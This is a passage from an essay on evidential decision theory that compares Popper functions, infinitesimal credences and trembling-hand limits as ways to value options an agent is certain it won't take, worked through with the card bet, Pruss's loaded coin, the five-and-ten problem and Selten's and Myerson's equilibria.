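Leaving the coin fair has probability 1 at rank 1, so it is worth $3, as before. Loading it has probability 0 at rank 1, so the agent uses rank 2, where P(heads|load) = 1/4, which gives loading the missing value of $2. Pruss mentions this repair, though he thinks it adds a lot of complications. It does keep the reasoning from being circular, because the agent can be certain that it won't load the coin and still assign loading the $2 value that explains why.

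The agent can also reconsider if the prize for tails rises to $20. It can use the same list to recalculate the value of both options and see that it should now load the coin, even though it was certain it wouldn't. If it then finds that it has loaded the coin, its credence in tails becomes 3/4, and conditioning has raised its credence in "loaded, tails" from 0 to 3/4. Easwaran explains that the principle that conditioning never raises a credence of zero holds only when the new information had positive credence. An agent with a Popper function can also condition on information that had credence zero, which can raise other credences from zero.

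A list can have more than two ranks. In Hájek's restaurant example, a diner might be certain of ordering the red wine, with the white wine at rank 2 and the shot of petrol at rank 3. The petrol has probability zero even given that the diner doesn't order the red, but the diner can still use rank 3 to work out what to expect from drinking it.

Jeffrey's theory can no longer use Bolker's theorem for this agent, because "the agent leaves the coin fair or loads it" is still worth exactly as much as leaving it fair, which violates Bolker's averaging axiom. Deriving the agent's credences and utilities from preferences alone will require another theorem.

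### What fixes x in the card bet

The coin example is easy because its description includes the 1/4. In the card bet, rank 1 gives 1/2 to "A and red" and 1/2 to "A and black". Rank 2 gives x to "B and red" and 1 − x to "B and black". These distributions satisfy every axiom for any x from 0 to 1. Since V(B) = 20x − 10, the agent can coherently give B any value from −10 to 10.

Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, shows that there is no logical connection between an agent's unconditional probabilities and its probabilities conditional on events of probability zero. Given two Popper functions defined on the same propositions, one can use the first for conditions to which it gives positive probability and the second for all other conditions, and the result is another Popper function.

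Popper functions are still an improvement, because they can represent the difference between an agent with x = 1/2 and one with x = 0.9, which the ratio formula could not. They also give some content to the claim that the card is independent of the choice, which now means P(red|B) = P(red|A) = 1/2. But suppose the evidence supports x = 0.9 and the agent has x = 0.1. It values B at −8 and chooses A without violating any axiom. Since it never chooses B, it never sees how the card turns out when it does. Its certainty that it won't choose B is as self-confirming as before, though B's expected utility is now unsupported by the evidence rather than undefined.

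One source for x is what the agent believed before it became certain. If x was 0.9 while B still had positive credence, the agent can keep the same proportions at rank 2. But the usual way to update a Popper function on new information E, which is to replace P(X|C) by P(X|C and E) for every condition C, does not preserve x. If the agent updates this way on "I will choose A", its new credences conditional on B are its old ones conditional on "A and B". That condition is a contradiction, so B becomes abnormal, and its value becomes 1 × 10 + 1 × (−10) = 0 whatever x was. Makinson points out that, in general, this kind of updating can turn a consistent condition from normal to abnormal. He mentions the possible reply that it is the wrong kind of updating for a function meant to handle conditions of probability zero. In the card bet, the agent should instead move the worlds where it chooses A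 to rank 1 and keep its old credences conditional on B at rank 2.

Information about the card doesn't cause this problem. Suppose x = 1/2 and a witness reports that the card is red. The witness is right 80% of the time, whatever the agent chooses. The agent can condition both ranks on the report, which raises the probability of red to 0.8 in each. B is then worth 20 × 0.8 − 10 = 6, so the agent should switch to B. But an agent that was certain from the outset, like one that deduces its choice from its own program, has no earlier credences about B to keep.

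Known chances are another possible source. David Lewis's Principal Principle requires an agent's credence in a proposition, given that its objective chance is c, to equal c. Hájek argues that this was always meant as a constraint on conditional credences, whether or not the agent has a credence in the condition. In Pruss's example, loading the coin makes the chance of heads 1/4, so the agent's credence in heads given that it loads the coin should also be 1/4, although the Popper axioms alone would allow 3/4.

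The sealed card is harder, because it is already red or black. On Lewis's view the past isn't chancy, so the chance that the card is red is now either 1 or 0. The agent needs to know how likely it is that the chance is 1 given that it chooses B, and that is just x again. Perhaps someone drew the card from a shuffled deck, and the chance of red was 1/2 at the time. This fixes x at 1/2 only if choosing B is no evidence about how the draw came out, which is the very thing in dispute. (Knowledge of what causes what might settle it, and some decision theorists build that knowledge into the value of an option.)

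The agent could also look at what happened to others. If 1,000 people chose B and the card was red for 900 of them, that is a good reason to set x at 0.9, and an evidential decision theorist can use it. But most of those people probably weren't certain that they would choose A. An agent who learned that it had done something it was certain it wouldn't do might begin to doubt the rest of its beliefs. Makinson discusses a similar suggestion by Jonny Blamey, that learning that something very improbable is true can be a reason to replace one's credences instead of conditioning them, whereas merely entertaining it is not. Evidential decision theorists value an option by what the agent would expect on *learning* that it had chosen it, so they can't simply ignore this doubt.

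These sources can give sensible answers, but the answers don't follow from the axioms. Someone who adopts Popper functions has to add a principle about which conditional credences are reasonable, and most of the disagreement about zero-credence options will be about that principle.

### The five-and-ten problem

The agent in the five-and-ten problem is certain that it will take the $5, and it gets a meaningless result when it conditions on taking the $10. Suppose that taking the $10 is contingent and, in the agent's model, entails having $10. As long as taking the $10 is a normal condition, a Popper function then gives P(has $10 | takes $10) = 1 rather than an arbitrary value. The agent values the $10 bill at $10 and the $5 bill at $5, so it takes the $10. Its certainty that it would take the $5 was mistaken but is no longer self-confirming, and the agent can correct it without first assigning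 a positive probability to taking the $10.

The entailment is essential because, if the agent's model includes worlds where the $10 bill is counterfeit, all of the probability at rank 2 can fall on those worlds. The agent then values the $10 bill at $0 and takes the $5. Its credences are coherent, and because it never takes the $10 bill, it never learns that it was wrong.

The repair fails in a different way if the agent can prove that it won't take the $10. Suppose the agent treats whatever it can prove from its own source code as certain under every condition. Then "I don't take the $10" has probability 1 even given that it does take it. This makes taking the $10 abnormal, so every outcome has probability 1 given that option, including both having $10 and having $0. If the agent lists $0, $5 and $10 as the possible outcomes, the formula adds them up to $15, and the agent takes the $10,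 but only by luck. If it also lists a fine of $100, the total is −$85 and it takes the $5. The proof-searching agent had the same problem with "if" sentences instead of probabilities.

A defender could reply that the agent is counting too much as logic. Makinson shows that the difference between Popper's system and Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's is largely a matter of background logic, since one can always strengthen the logic so that the abnormal conditions are exactly the inconsistent ones. One could instead weaken the agent's logic so that facts about what its program returns don't count as logical truths. Taking the $10 could then be a normal condition with probability zero. This keeps the value defined, but the agent now needs credences about what else is true if its program returns something that it provably doesn't return. In the simple problem, taking the $10 entails having $10, which settles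 the value. In a problem where other programs depend on the agent's output, the axioms give very little guidance, and the agent may have no earlier credences, known chances or track record to use instead.

### Objections to primitive conditional probability

Some of the best examples in favour of Popper functions are also awkward for them. The dart example relies on symmetry, because no part of the line is special. Pruss (2013) considers a point chosen from a square, with probabilities that stay the same under every shift of the square (points shifted off one edge re-enter at the opposite edge). He shows that every line segment to which such a Popper measure applies is abnormal, meaning that every proposition has probability 1 given that the point lies on that segment. This is no better than having no answer. Pruss concludes that Popper functions don't help much with conditions of probability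 zero.

In a comment on his own post, he adds that for a bounded region of the plane there is probably a Popper function for which only the empty set is abnormal. So one can have the missing probabilities by giving up some of the symmetry. This is a real loss in geometry, but it matters much less to an agent choosing between two options, since a finite ranked list can make every option normal and the options needn't be symmetrical.

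In *On the Imprecision of Full Conditional Probabilities*, Wheeler and Cozman raise an objection that also applies to finite cases. They imagine a fair coin that has probability zero of landing on its edge, and whose edge is half amber and half blue. If it lands heads, someone tosses a second coin whose edge is one-third amber and two-thirds blue. If it lands tails, the second coin's edge is two-thirds amber and one-third blue. If it lands on its edge, the second coin is just like the first. This description seems complete, but it doesn't settle how likely it is that the first coin landed heads and the second landed on blue, given that exactly one of them landed on its edge.

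Any answer from 0 to 2/3 is consistent with the description. If the first coin landing on its edge ranks above the second coin doing so, the answer is 0. If the highest-ranked case is the second coin landing on its edge after heads, the answer is 2/3. The description omits how events of probability zero compare with each other, which would not need to be specified separately if their probabilities were positive. Wheeler and Cozman conclude that anyone who takes conditional probability as basic should accept that some probabilities have no exact value, and should represent opinions by sets of functions.

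This is a problem for someone who wants an exact number for everything, but an agent can often choose without one. To value B, it needs probabilities conditional on B, but not a ranking of B against other zero-credence options. It may not need an exact x either. If it can say only that x lies between 0.3 and 0.5, then B is worth between −4 and 0, and A is better across that whole range. The choice stays open only if the range includes 0.6. But coherence alone allows any x from 0 to 1, so the agent still needs some reason to narrow the range.

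Brickhill and Horsten raise a more basic doubt about whether a function that satisfies these axioms has to be a kind of probability at all. Its values for infinite sets could seem unrelated to its values for the points in those sets. They answer with a theorem that for every Popper function, there is a probability function, with infinitesimal values allowed, that gives every possible proposition a positive probability and whose conditional probabilities differ from the Popper function's by at most an infinitesimal. They argue that if infinitesimal probabilities make sense, Popper functions can't be far wrong. Easwaran notes that many different infinitesimal functions match the same Popper function, and he doubts that the extra detail corresponds to anything in an agent's beliefs. The theorem is good evidence that the axioms are reasonable, but it doesn't help to choose x, because every value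 of x in the card bet has an infinitesimal counterpart.

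## Infinitesimal credences

A Popper function leaves the agent's credence in a rejected option at zero and no longer defines conditional credence by the ratio formula. In 1980 David Lewis and Brian Skyrms each suggested keeping the formula and assigning a positive infinitesimal credence to any proposition that is possible but too improbable for any positive real number. If a rejected option has such a credence, the agent can divide by it.

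Easwaran sets out their reasons, which support regularity in general. Lewis wanted an agent to be able to condition on anything that is true in some possible world, and the ratio formula allows this only if all such propositions have positive credence. He and Skyrms also thought it stubborn to start with a credence of zero, because conditioning on ordinary evidence would never raise it. Neither reason is strong. Popper functions already let an agent condition on propositions with credence zero. And as Easwaran points out, starting with an infinitesimal credence is just as stubborn, because the credence stays infinitesimal unless the agent learns something that itself had an infinitesimal credence. Infinitesimals might still be useful for valuing rejected options, even if rationality doesn't require regularity.

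### Hyperreal numbers and standard parts

Abraham Robinson showed in the 1960s that infinitesimals are consistent with ordinary arithmetic. Easwaran's version of the proof starts with every true sentence about the real numbers in a language that can talk about individual numbers but not about sets of them. It then adds a new symbol c, the sentence "c is greater than 0" and, for each positive real number r, the sentence "c is less than r". Any finite selection of these sentences is true if c is a small enough positive real number. The compactness theorem, a standard result in logic, then implies that there is a number system in which all the sentences are true together, and c is infinitesimal in that system.

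Mathematicians call the numbers in such a system hyperreals. They include the real numbers, other infinitesimals such as 2c and c², and infinitely large numbers such as 1/c. The usual rules of algebra still hold, so 2c/c = 2. Since c²/c = c, c² is infinitesimal even compared with c. Analyzing a choice between a few options doesn't require all the hyperreals. Halpern describes a much smaller system, R(ε), which contains the real numbers, one infinitesimal ε, and everything you can get from them by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing.

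Any hyperreal that lies between two real numbers has exactly one nearest real number, called its standard part. If c is infinitesimal, the standard part of 3 + 5c is 3, and the standard part of c is 0. Rounding an infinitesimal credence to the nearest real number therefore gives zero, which again leaves the option's evidential expected utility undefined.

### The card bet with infinitesimal credences

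Let d be a positive infinitesimal, and let a and b be positive real numbers. Suppose that the agent in the card bet is all but certain to choose A, and that

P(B and red) = ad

P(B and black) = bd

Then P(B) = (a + b)d, and the ratio formula gives

x = P(red|B) = ad / (a + b)d = a/(a + b)

The d cancels and leaves an ordinary real number. Since V(B) = 20x − 10,

V(B) = 10(a − b)/(a + b)

So B has a value, which depends only on the ratio of a to b. If the two credences differ in order, as d and d² do, then x is infinitely close to 0 or 1. For example, if P(B and red) = d and P(B and black) = d², then x = d/(d + d²) = 1/(1 + d), which is infinitesimally less than 1.

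| P(B and red) | P(B and black) | x | V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | d | 1/2 | 0 |
| 9d | d | 0.9 | 8 |
| d | 9d | 0.1 | −8 |
| d | d² | infinitely close to 1 | infinitely close to 10 |
| d² | d | infinitely close to 0 | infinitely close to −10 |

All the credences in the first two columns round to zero, yet the differences between them decide whether the agent should choose B. As with a badly chosen Popper function, the possibility of a counterfeit can mislead the agent in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent gives infinitesimal credence d to taking the $10 bill and finding it counterfeit, and d² to taking it and finding it genuine. The expected value of taking the bill is then 10 × d²/(d + d²) dollars, which is less than 10d, so the agent takes the $5. If a bank clerk who is right 99% of the time then says the bill is genuine, the odds that it is genuine rise from d to 99d, which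 is still infinitesimal, so the agent still takes the $5.

Infinitesimals do restore some things that a credence of zero had broken. The usual test for independence, P(red and B) = P(red) × P(B), was true whatever x was. Now, if the agent splits the rest of its credence evenly between "A and red" and "A and black", the test holds only when a = b, so independence once again implies x = 1/2. Bolker's averaging axiom also holds again. With a = b = 1, for example, V(A or B) = (1 − 2d) × 2 + 2d × 0 = 2 − 4d, which lies strictly between the values of B and A. (Bolker's theorem still doesn't cover this agent, because the credences it delivers are real numbers.)

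### Popper functions, lexicographic systems and infinitesimals

Vann McGee proved in 1994 that Popper functions are what remains of infinitesimal credences after rounding. His result applies to any algebra of propositions, meaning a collection that contains the negation of each of its members and the conjunction of any two. Let P give each proposition a hyperreal probability that is at least 0, give 1 to the trivially true proposition, and add up over any finite number of incompatible propositions. Whenever P(A) > 0, define

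the new probability of X given A = the standard part of P(X and A)/P(A)

and treat any A with P(A) = 0 as abnormal. The result is always a Popper function, and every Popper function on the algebra comes from some hyperreal P in this way. P needn't be regular, and it needn't add up over infinite collections, though a larger algebra may need a larger system of hyperreals. Halpern proves a version for functions that do add up over countably infinite collections, given a suitable definition of infinite sums of hyperreals.

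McGee took his theorem to show that the two approaches "amount to the same thing". Halpern disagrees, because many hyperreal functions round to the same Popper function but don't all lead to the same choices.

To measure the difference, Halpern uses the lexicographic probability systems of the economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel (1991). Such a system is a sequence of ordinary probability distributions, like the ranked list that represents a Popper function, except that several distributions may give positive probability to the same world. The agent compares bets by their expected utility under the first distribution and uses the second only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. One can turn a sequence of three distributions into a single hyperreal function by weighting them:

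(1 − ε − ε²) × first + ε × second + ε² × third

A list of two works the same way, with weights 1 − ε and ε. For Pruss's coin, this gives "loaded, heads" a credence of ε/4 and "loaded, tails" a credence of 3ε/4, so the value of loading under the ratio formula is $2.

Halpern counts two representations as equivalent if they rank every pair of bets with real-valued payoffs the same way. When there are finitely many possible worlds, every lexicographic system has an equivalent hyperreal function, and vice versa. It doesn't matter which infinitesimal is used for ε. When there are infinitely many worlds, every lexicographic system still has a hyperreal equivalent, but some hyperreal functions have no lexicographic equivalent. One of Halpern's examples is a lottery over the natural numbers in which any set of n numbers has probability nε.

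### Ties that infinitesimals break

If a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 in the card bet, then x = 0.6 and B is worth exactly 2, the same as A. Now add d to a and subtract it from b. Then x = 0.6 + d, and

V(B) = 20(0.6 + d) − 10 = 2 + 20d

B is now better than A, but by less than any positive real number. A would be better if it paid 2.000001. A Popper function keeps only the standard part of x, which is 0.6, so it can't represent this preference. Halpern gives another example, using bets on two worlds whose probabilities are 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε. No Popper function reproduces the agent's preferences between these bets, however one defines expected utility for it. But it is hard to imagine evidence that would support x = 0.6 + d over x = 0.6, so the extra precision may not be very useful.

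Hájek gives a more convincing example in *Staying Regular?*. The agent can take a free ticket that pays a million dollars if an infinitely fine dart lands exactly on the midpoint of a line, or take nothing. If its credence in hitting the midpoint is zero, both options have an expected utility of zero, although the agent might win money with the ticket and can't lose any. If its credence is an infinitesimal d, the ticket is worth 1,000,000d dollars, which is more than nothing. Hájek agrees that the ticket is better, but he takes this to be a counterexample to expected utility theory as usually interpreted. Easwaran suggests breaking such ties without infinitesimals, by a rule that a possible gain with no possible loss is favourable.

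### Too many possibilities

Hájek's objection to infinitesimals uses the same dart example. If the points on the line correspond to real numbers, infinitesimals can give every point a positive probability. But suppose the line also has a point for every hyperreal between 0 and 1. For every infinitesimal e, each point lies inside an interval of width e, and if the dart is equally likely to hit any two intervals of the same width, its probability of hitting that interval is e. The probability of hitting the point is then smaller than every infinitesimal in the system, so it is zero. A defender of regularity can bring in a larger system with still smaller infinitesimals, and the opponent can then add more points. Hájek compares this to an arms race, and Pruss has proved that whatever system the defender chooses, the opponent can add enough points to defeat it.

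Pruss's theorem doesn't assume that the dart is fair. *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures* (Hofweber 2014) gives the main idea of the proof. For any system of hyperreals, there is a set of outcomes with more members than the system has numbers. If these outcomes are put in order, the set of outcomes before each one gets larger as one moves along the order. If every outcome has positive probability, each of these sets must be more probable than all the smaller ones, which would take more different probabilities than the system has numbers.

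Hofweber accepts the theorem but thinks we should look at the outcomes first and then choose a system of hyperreals large enough for them. Such a system always exists, and it can match any real-valued probability function to within an infinitesimal. He compares this to counting, where the natural numbers work for finite collections even though they can't measure infinite ones. Hájek objects that Kolmogorov's standard theory fixes the range of possible probabilities in advance. That is true, but Hofweber's change seems small, since he keeps the other axioms, with additivity for finite collections.

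The dispute hardly affects an agent with finitely many options. The card bet has four relevant possibilities, and all of them can have positive probability even in R(ε). Levi's agent can accept a bet at any price between 0 and 1, so it has infinitely many options, but no more than there are points on the first dart's line. With infinitesimals, each price can therefore have positive credence too.

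Symmetry also causes trouble for regularity. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* describes a spoke from the centre of a dartboard to its edge, together with all the spokes produced by repeatedly rotating it by one radian. No two of these spokes coincide, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. Rotating the whole set by one radian gives the same set without its first spoke. A regular probability function must give the rotated set a lower probability than the original, so it can't treat all directions on the board alike. This problem can't arise with finitely many possibilities, because rearranging a finite set never leaves out a member. An agent in the card bet can treat red and black alike by setting a = b, but that is correct only if choosing B is no evidence about the card.

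### Which infinitesimal?

Pruss has also argued that nothing makes one infinitesimal probability more reasonable than another. Suppose an agent multiplies the infinitesimal part of each credence by 5 and leaves the standard part unchanged. The new credences still obey the laws of probability, and the agent ranks all bets with real-valued payoffs as before. In the card bet, the agent's credence in B rises from (a + b)d to 5(a + b)d, but x stays the same.

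*Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* (2020) and *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals* (2020) reply that all of Pruss's alternative probabilities are external. In Robinson's framework, ordinary mathematical reasoning carries over to internal sets and functions but may not carry over to external ones. A lottery can have N tickets, where N is infinitely large but the framework treats the set of tickets as if it were finite. The only fair internal probability function for this lottery gives each ticket a probability of 1/N. Someone who has already chosen N and accepts only internal functions therefore has no further choice of probability function.

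This is a good reply for lotteries, but it doesn't help with the card bet, which has only four possibilities, so that every choice of a and b gives an internal function. Pruss's objection isn't very damaging there either, because d cancels, and choosing d is like choosing a unit of measurement. (Halpern notes that the choice can matter for independence. Two propositions that each have probability ε are independent if their conjunction has probability ε² but not if it has ε³, even when this makes no difference to any preference between bets.) The choice that matters in the card bet is the proportion of a to b. A defender can fairly say that the laws of probability don't fix ordinary credences either. An agent that had x = 0.9 before it made up its mind can keep a and b in the same proportion. But an agent that was certain from the outset needs some other reason to choose them, just as it did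 to choose x with a Popper function.

Easwaran doubts that a physical agent could have hyperreal credences. He assumes that an agent's credences depend on the physical state of the world and that real numbers can describe that state completely. He also assumes that this dependence is simple enough for standard set theory to prove, without the axiom of choice, that it exists. But without that axiom, set theory can't prove that there is any function from real numbers to Robinson's infinitesimals. He concludes that no agent has such credences in ordinary propositions. Defenders of infinitesimal credences could deny one of these assumptions. They can also use simpler infinitesimals, since Easwaran limits his conclusion to Robinson's hyperreals. The argument doesn't apply to R(ε), because one can write each of its members as a list of real numbers, such as (2, 3) for 2 + 3ε. Easwaran thinks it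 is mostly a question of terminology whether such a list is a new kind of number or just several real numbers.

### Whether the agent is still certain

An agent that gives B an infinitesimal credence isn't strictly certain that it will choose A, because its credence in A is 1 − (a + b)d, which is less than 1. But the original problem was about agents that are certain what they will do. If Pruss's perfectly rational agent knows that it won't load the coin, giving it an infinitesimal doubt seems to replace the problem with an easier one.

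Defenders can reply that this doubt is too small to count against certainty in the ordinary sense. If a = b = 1, the agent will risk a million dollars to win one cent by betting that it will choose A. Its expected gain is 0.01 × (1 − 2d) − 1,000,000 × 2d dollars, which is positive. As long as it can win some real amount, the agent bets as though it had no doubt. On this view, people who say they are certain what they will do have a credence infinitely close to 1, and only a proposition that couldn't be false should get a credence of exactly 1.

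This is plausible for someone who has made up their mind, but less so for an agent that has deduced its choice from its own program. Regularity doesn't clearly require such an agent to have any doubt. Hájek points out that a rational person can give credence zero to some logically possible propositions, such as "Clinton is the number 17". He also rejects the version of regularity he finds most plausible, which requires positive credence only for live possibilities, roughly those the agent isn't certain are false. After the deduction, B is no longer a live possibility in this sense, even if the agent is still able to choose it. The agent can then give B credence zero without violating this version of regularity, and the ratio formula fails again.

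To prevent this, a defender needs the stronger principle that an agent must give positive credence to every act it can perform, including those it can prove it won't perform. This is hard to accept as a principle about what to believe, because the agent would have to doubt something it has proved. It is easier to accept as a rule for comparing options, but then the infinitesimals would be part of the method of comparison, and the agent's actual credence in B could still be zero.

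## Trembles: values as limits of small errors

An agent can use tiny probabilities to compare its options without believing that any of those probabilities is really positive. Since the 1970s, game theorists have imagined players who occasionally act by mistake, worked out what each player should do given the mistakes, and then let the probability of a mistake shrink to zero. Every probability before the limit is an ordinary positive number, so the ratio formula always applies. Skyrms's limiting values at the moment of choice and Pruss's reading of Good's theorem are limits of much the same kind, but game theorists have studied in more detail what such limits depend on.

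### Selten's trembling hand

The economist Reinhard Selten developed the idea to deal with threats that nobody ever has to carry out. In a simple case adapted from van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), a newcomer decides whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it gets 1 and the firm already there gets 3. If it enters, the firm can fight, which leaves both with 0, or give way, which gives the newcomer 3 and the firm 1.

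Suppose the firm plans to fight and the newcomer therefore stays out. Neither can do better by changing its own plan alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the plan to fight is foolish, because if the newcomer did enter, the firm would do better to give way. The plan can still be part of an equilibrium because entry has probability zero, so a bad response to entry doesn't lower the firm's expected payoff. The agent that always takes the $5 is in a similar position, since it never finds out that it is wrong about the $10.

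Now let the newcomer enter by mistake with probability e. The firm can expect 3(1 − e) if it plans to fight and 3(1 − e) + e if it plans to give way. Giving way is better however small e is. The newcomer can work this out too, so it enters on purpose.

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, made this into a general definition. He had already proposed a simpler test that rules out the firm's threat, and had called the equilibria that pass it "perfect". Selten now calls that name premature, because the simpler test misses some bad plans in parts of a game that the players never reach. In the new model, as van Damme describes it, a player who has to choose suffers from "momentary insanity" with some small probability ε, and an unspecified psychological mechanism then makes the choice. If the player intends an act c with probability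 s(c), and the mechanism picks c with probability σ(c), then

actual probability of c = (1 − ε) × s(c) + ε × σ(c)

The mechanism gives every act a positive probability, so every part of the game has some chance of being reached. The players know about the mistakes and take them into account when choosing what to intend. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of the equilibria of these games as ε goes to zero. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium if the players never forget what they knew or did.

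Under this definition, an equilibrium counts as perfect if at least one sequence of shrinking mistakes leads to it, even if other sequences would not.

### Which mistakes are likelier

This leniency matters when a player can make more than one mistake. In another of van Damme's examples (with one payoff filled in), the first player can exit, which gives both players 2, or play Top or Bottom. The second player picks Left or Right without seeing the first player's choice. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

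| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Top | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

Suppose both players expect the first to take the exit. The second player's choice then matters only if the first slips. If the first slips into Bottom with probability e and into Top with probability e², a slip is almost certain to be into Bottom, so the second player should pick Right. Top would then give the first player only 1, so the first player should take the exit. This arrangement passes Selten's test as applied to the table.

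But it is odd to expect mostly slips into Bottom, which is worse for the first player than Top whatever the second player does. *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (Myerson 1978) defines a stricter notion, proper equilibrium, that excludes such cases. If one act has a lower expected payoff than another, the player may choose the worse act at most e times as often as the better one. Worse mistakes therefore become relatively rarer as e shrinks. In the table, a slip is now almost certain to be Top, so the second player picks Left. The first player can then get 3 from Top and has no reason to take the exit. Myerson proved that every finite game of this form has a proper equilibrium and that all proper equilibria are perfect.

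The rationale is that people take more care to avoid worse mistakes. This is plausible for Hájek's diner, who is more likely to order the wrong wine by accident than the petrol. It is less plausible for a computer program with a faulty memory chip, since the chip doesn't fail less often when the resulting mistake would be worse.

In *Sequential Equilibria*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) apply the same device to beliefs. They require each player to have credences about how the game has gone so far, even at points the players were certain they would never reach. They derive these credences from a sequence of strategies that give every act positive probability and converge on the strategies in question. At each step the ratio formula gives the player's conditional credences, and the limits of these are the credences the player should have.

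Selten's test requires a player's choice to be best at every step of the sequence, whereas Kreps and Wilson's requires this only at the limit. Suppose that in the card bet P(red|B) is 0.6 + e at each step. B is then worth 2 + 20e, which beats A's 2 for every positive e but only ties with it in the limit. Selten's test would require B, while Kreps and Wilson's would allow either option. Van Damme reports that the two tests select the same equilibria for almost all payoffs.

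### The trembling value of an option

Evidential decision theory can borrow this directly. For each small positive e, let P_e be a set of credences that gives every option positive probability and approaches the agent's actual credences as e goes to zero. The trembling value of an option B is

the limit, as e goes to 0, of the sum over the outcomes O of P_e(O|B) × U(O)

In Pruss's coin example, if the agent loads the coin by mistake with probability e and the mistake doesn't affect how a loaded coin lands, loading is worth $2 for every positive e, and therefore also in the limit as e goes to zero.

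In the card bet, let r be the probability that the agent slips into B if the card is red, and s the probability that it does so if the card is black. Each colour has probability 1/2, so

x = P(red|B) = (r/2) / (r/2 + s/2) = r/(r + s)

If the agent slips equally often either way, with r = s = e, then x = 1/2 and B is worth 0, so the agent is right to choose A. But if it slips at rate e when the card is red and at rate e² when it is black, then x = 1/(1 + e), just as it was 1/(1 + d) with infinitesimal credences of d and d², and B is worth 20/(1 + e) − 10.

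| e | x | V(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 8.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 9.80 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 9.98 |
| limit | 1 | 10 |

If the rates are reversed, B's trembling value is −10. If the slips keep switching from one pattern to the other as e shrinks, x does not converge, so B has no trembling value.

Trembles produce only values that Popper functions can also produce. In a finite problem, the limiting conditional credences form a Popper function in which every possible option is normal. One can also construct trembles from such a Popper function by weighting a ranked list as before, with e in place of the infinitesimal. Game theorists know the connection well. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), who devised lexicographic probability systems, also characterize Selten's and Myerson's equilibria in terms of individual decision theory.

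Trembles add an account of where x comes from. It depends on how the agent's mistakes are related to the card, which one could investigate for some agents. For example, red cards might have a faint mark on the back that draws the agent's hand without the agent noticing. Slips into B would then be more common with red cards.

Selten's model excludes this possibility. The agent can't see the card, so it faces only one choice, and the model allows only one ε and one σ for that choice. Therefore r = s and x = 1/2. Selten also assumes that mistakes at different points in a game are independent. These assumptions are reasonable for a twitch of the hand, and they explain why game theorists can often get a definite answer. But an evidential decision theorist can't accept them in general, because evidential decision theory differs from causal decision theory precisely when an act is a sign of something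 the agent can't see. If 900 of 1,000 people who chose B had red cards, B's value under Selten's trembles would still be 0.

Myerson's rule doesn't determine x either. It limits how often the agent slips into B, but not how those slips divide between red and black cards. The rule depends on the payoff the player expects. B loses the agent 12 if the card is black and gains it 8 if the card is red, but an agent that can't see the card can't take more care when it is black.

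### Mistakes that carry information

Some game theorists treat one mistake as evidence about another. In *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, Dilmé (2025) interprets trembles as a small chance that a player is irrational and follows a fixed plan. One of the paper's examples, from Philip Reny, shows how much this can matter. Player 1 can end the game with a payoff of 2 for each player, or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 can end it with 1 each, or continue. If player 2 also continues, player 1 chooses between 0 each and 3 each.

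Two rational players should continue to the end and get 3 each. But suppose player 1 has a 1/n chance of being committed to continuing and then choosing 0, and a 1/n² chance of being committed to continuing and then choosing 3. If a rational player 1 would end the game at once, player 2 gets to move only when player 1 is irrational, and the odds are then n to 1 that player 1 will choose 0. For n above 2, player 2 should therefore stop. A rational player 1 expects this and so does end the game at once. As n grows, the chance that anyone is irrational approaches zero, yet two rational players still get 2 each instead of 3.

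Selten's trembles give the opposite result. If player 1 continues by mistake, the mistake says nothing about the next move, so player 2 expects player 1 to choose 3 and continues as well. The disagreement is over what a player should conclude from an act that wasn't supposed to happen, and taking a limit doesn't resolve it. (An agent that considers its own unexpected act faces the same question.)

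Kreps and Wilson's motivation for using limits ran into a related difficulty. They thought that a player who reached an unexpected point would form a new hypothesis about how the others had been playing, and that limiting beliefs would always fit some such hypothesis. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that limiting beliefs may not fit any. Van Damme thinks it is a mistake to require a new hypothesis, because rational players who can foresee the whole game would have had to reconsider at the start. That is a fair defence of limits as a mathematical device, but it is less helpful to an evidential decision theorist, since an agent that really learned it had chosen B would probably look for an explanation.

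The firm in the market example allows for the newcomer's mistakes, but under evidential decision theory an agent valuing B has to allow for its own. Hájek points out that trembling-hand equilibrium already gives each player probabilities for its own trembles, though some game theorists would rather keep these out of a player's reasoning. Van Damme describes a player who can secure a payoff of 1 by making two moves correctly, but who can also leave the second move to someone else. Selten's test lets the player hand over the move because it thinks the other player is less likely to make a mistake. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, note that Selten's equilibria can be inadmissible in games with successive moves, meaning that they can include a strategy that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse. Van Damme's own proposal, quasi-perfect equilibrium,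 has each player allow for the mistakes of others and ignore its own later ones. Evidential decision theory can't ignore the agent's own mistakes, because the act it is trying to value is one of them.

### An agent that responds to its own slips

When slips occur at rates e and e², B has a trembling value of 10 and A is worth 2. An agent that maximizes expected utility should therefore not be certain that it will choose A. But choosing B deliberately is evidence of something different from choosing B by a slip.

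Let q be the probability that the agent decides on B. Suppose that this decision is independent of the card, that the agent always carries it out, and that it still slips into B at the old rates when it decides on A. Then

P(B|red) = q + (1 − q)e

P(B|black) = q + (1 − q)e²

x = [q + (1 − q)e] / [2q + (1 − q)(e + e²)]

The options tie when x = 0.6. Solving for q gives q/(1 − q) = 2e − 3e², so q is about 2e when e is small. The results for e = 0.01 are below.

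| Probability of deciding on B | x | V(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 9.80 |
| 0.0193 | 0.600 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.521 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.00 |

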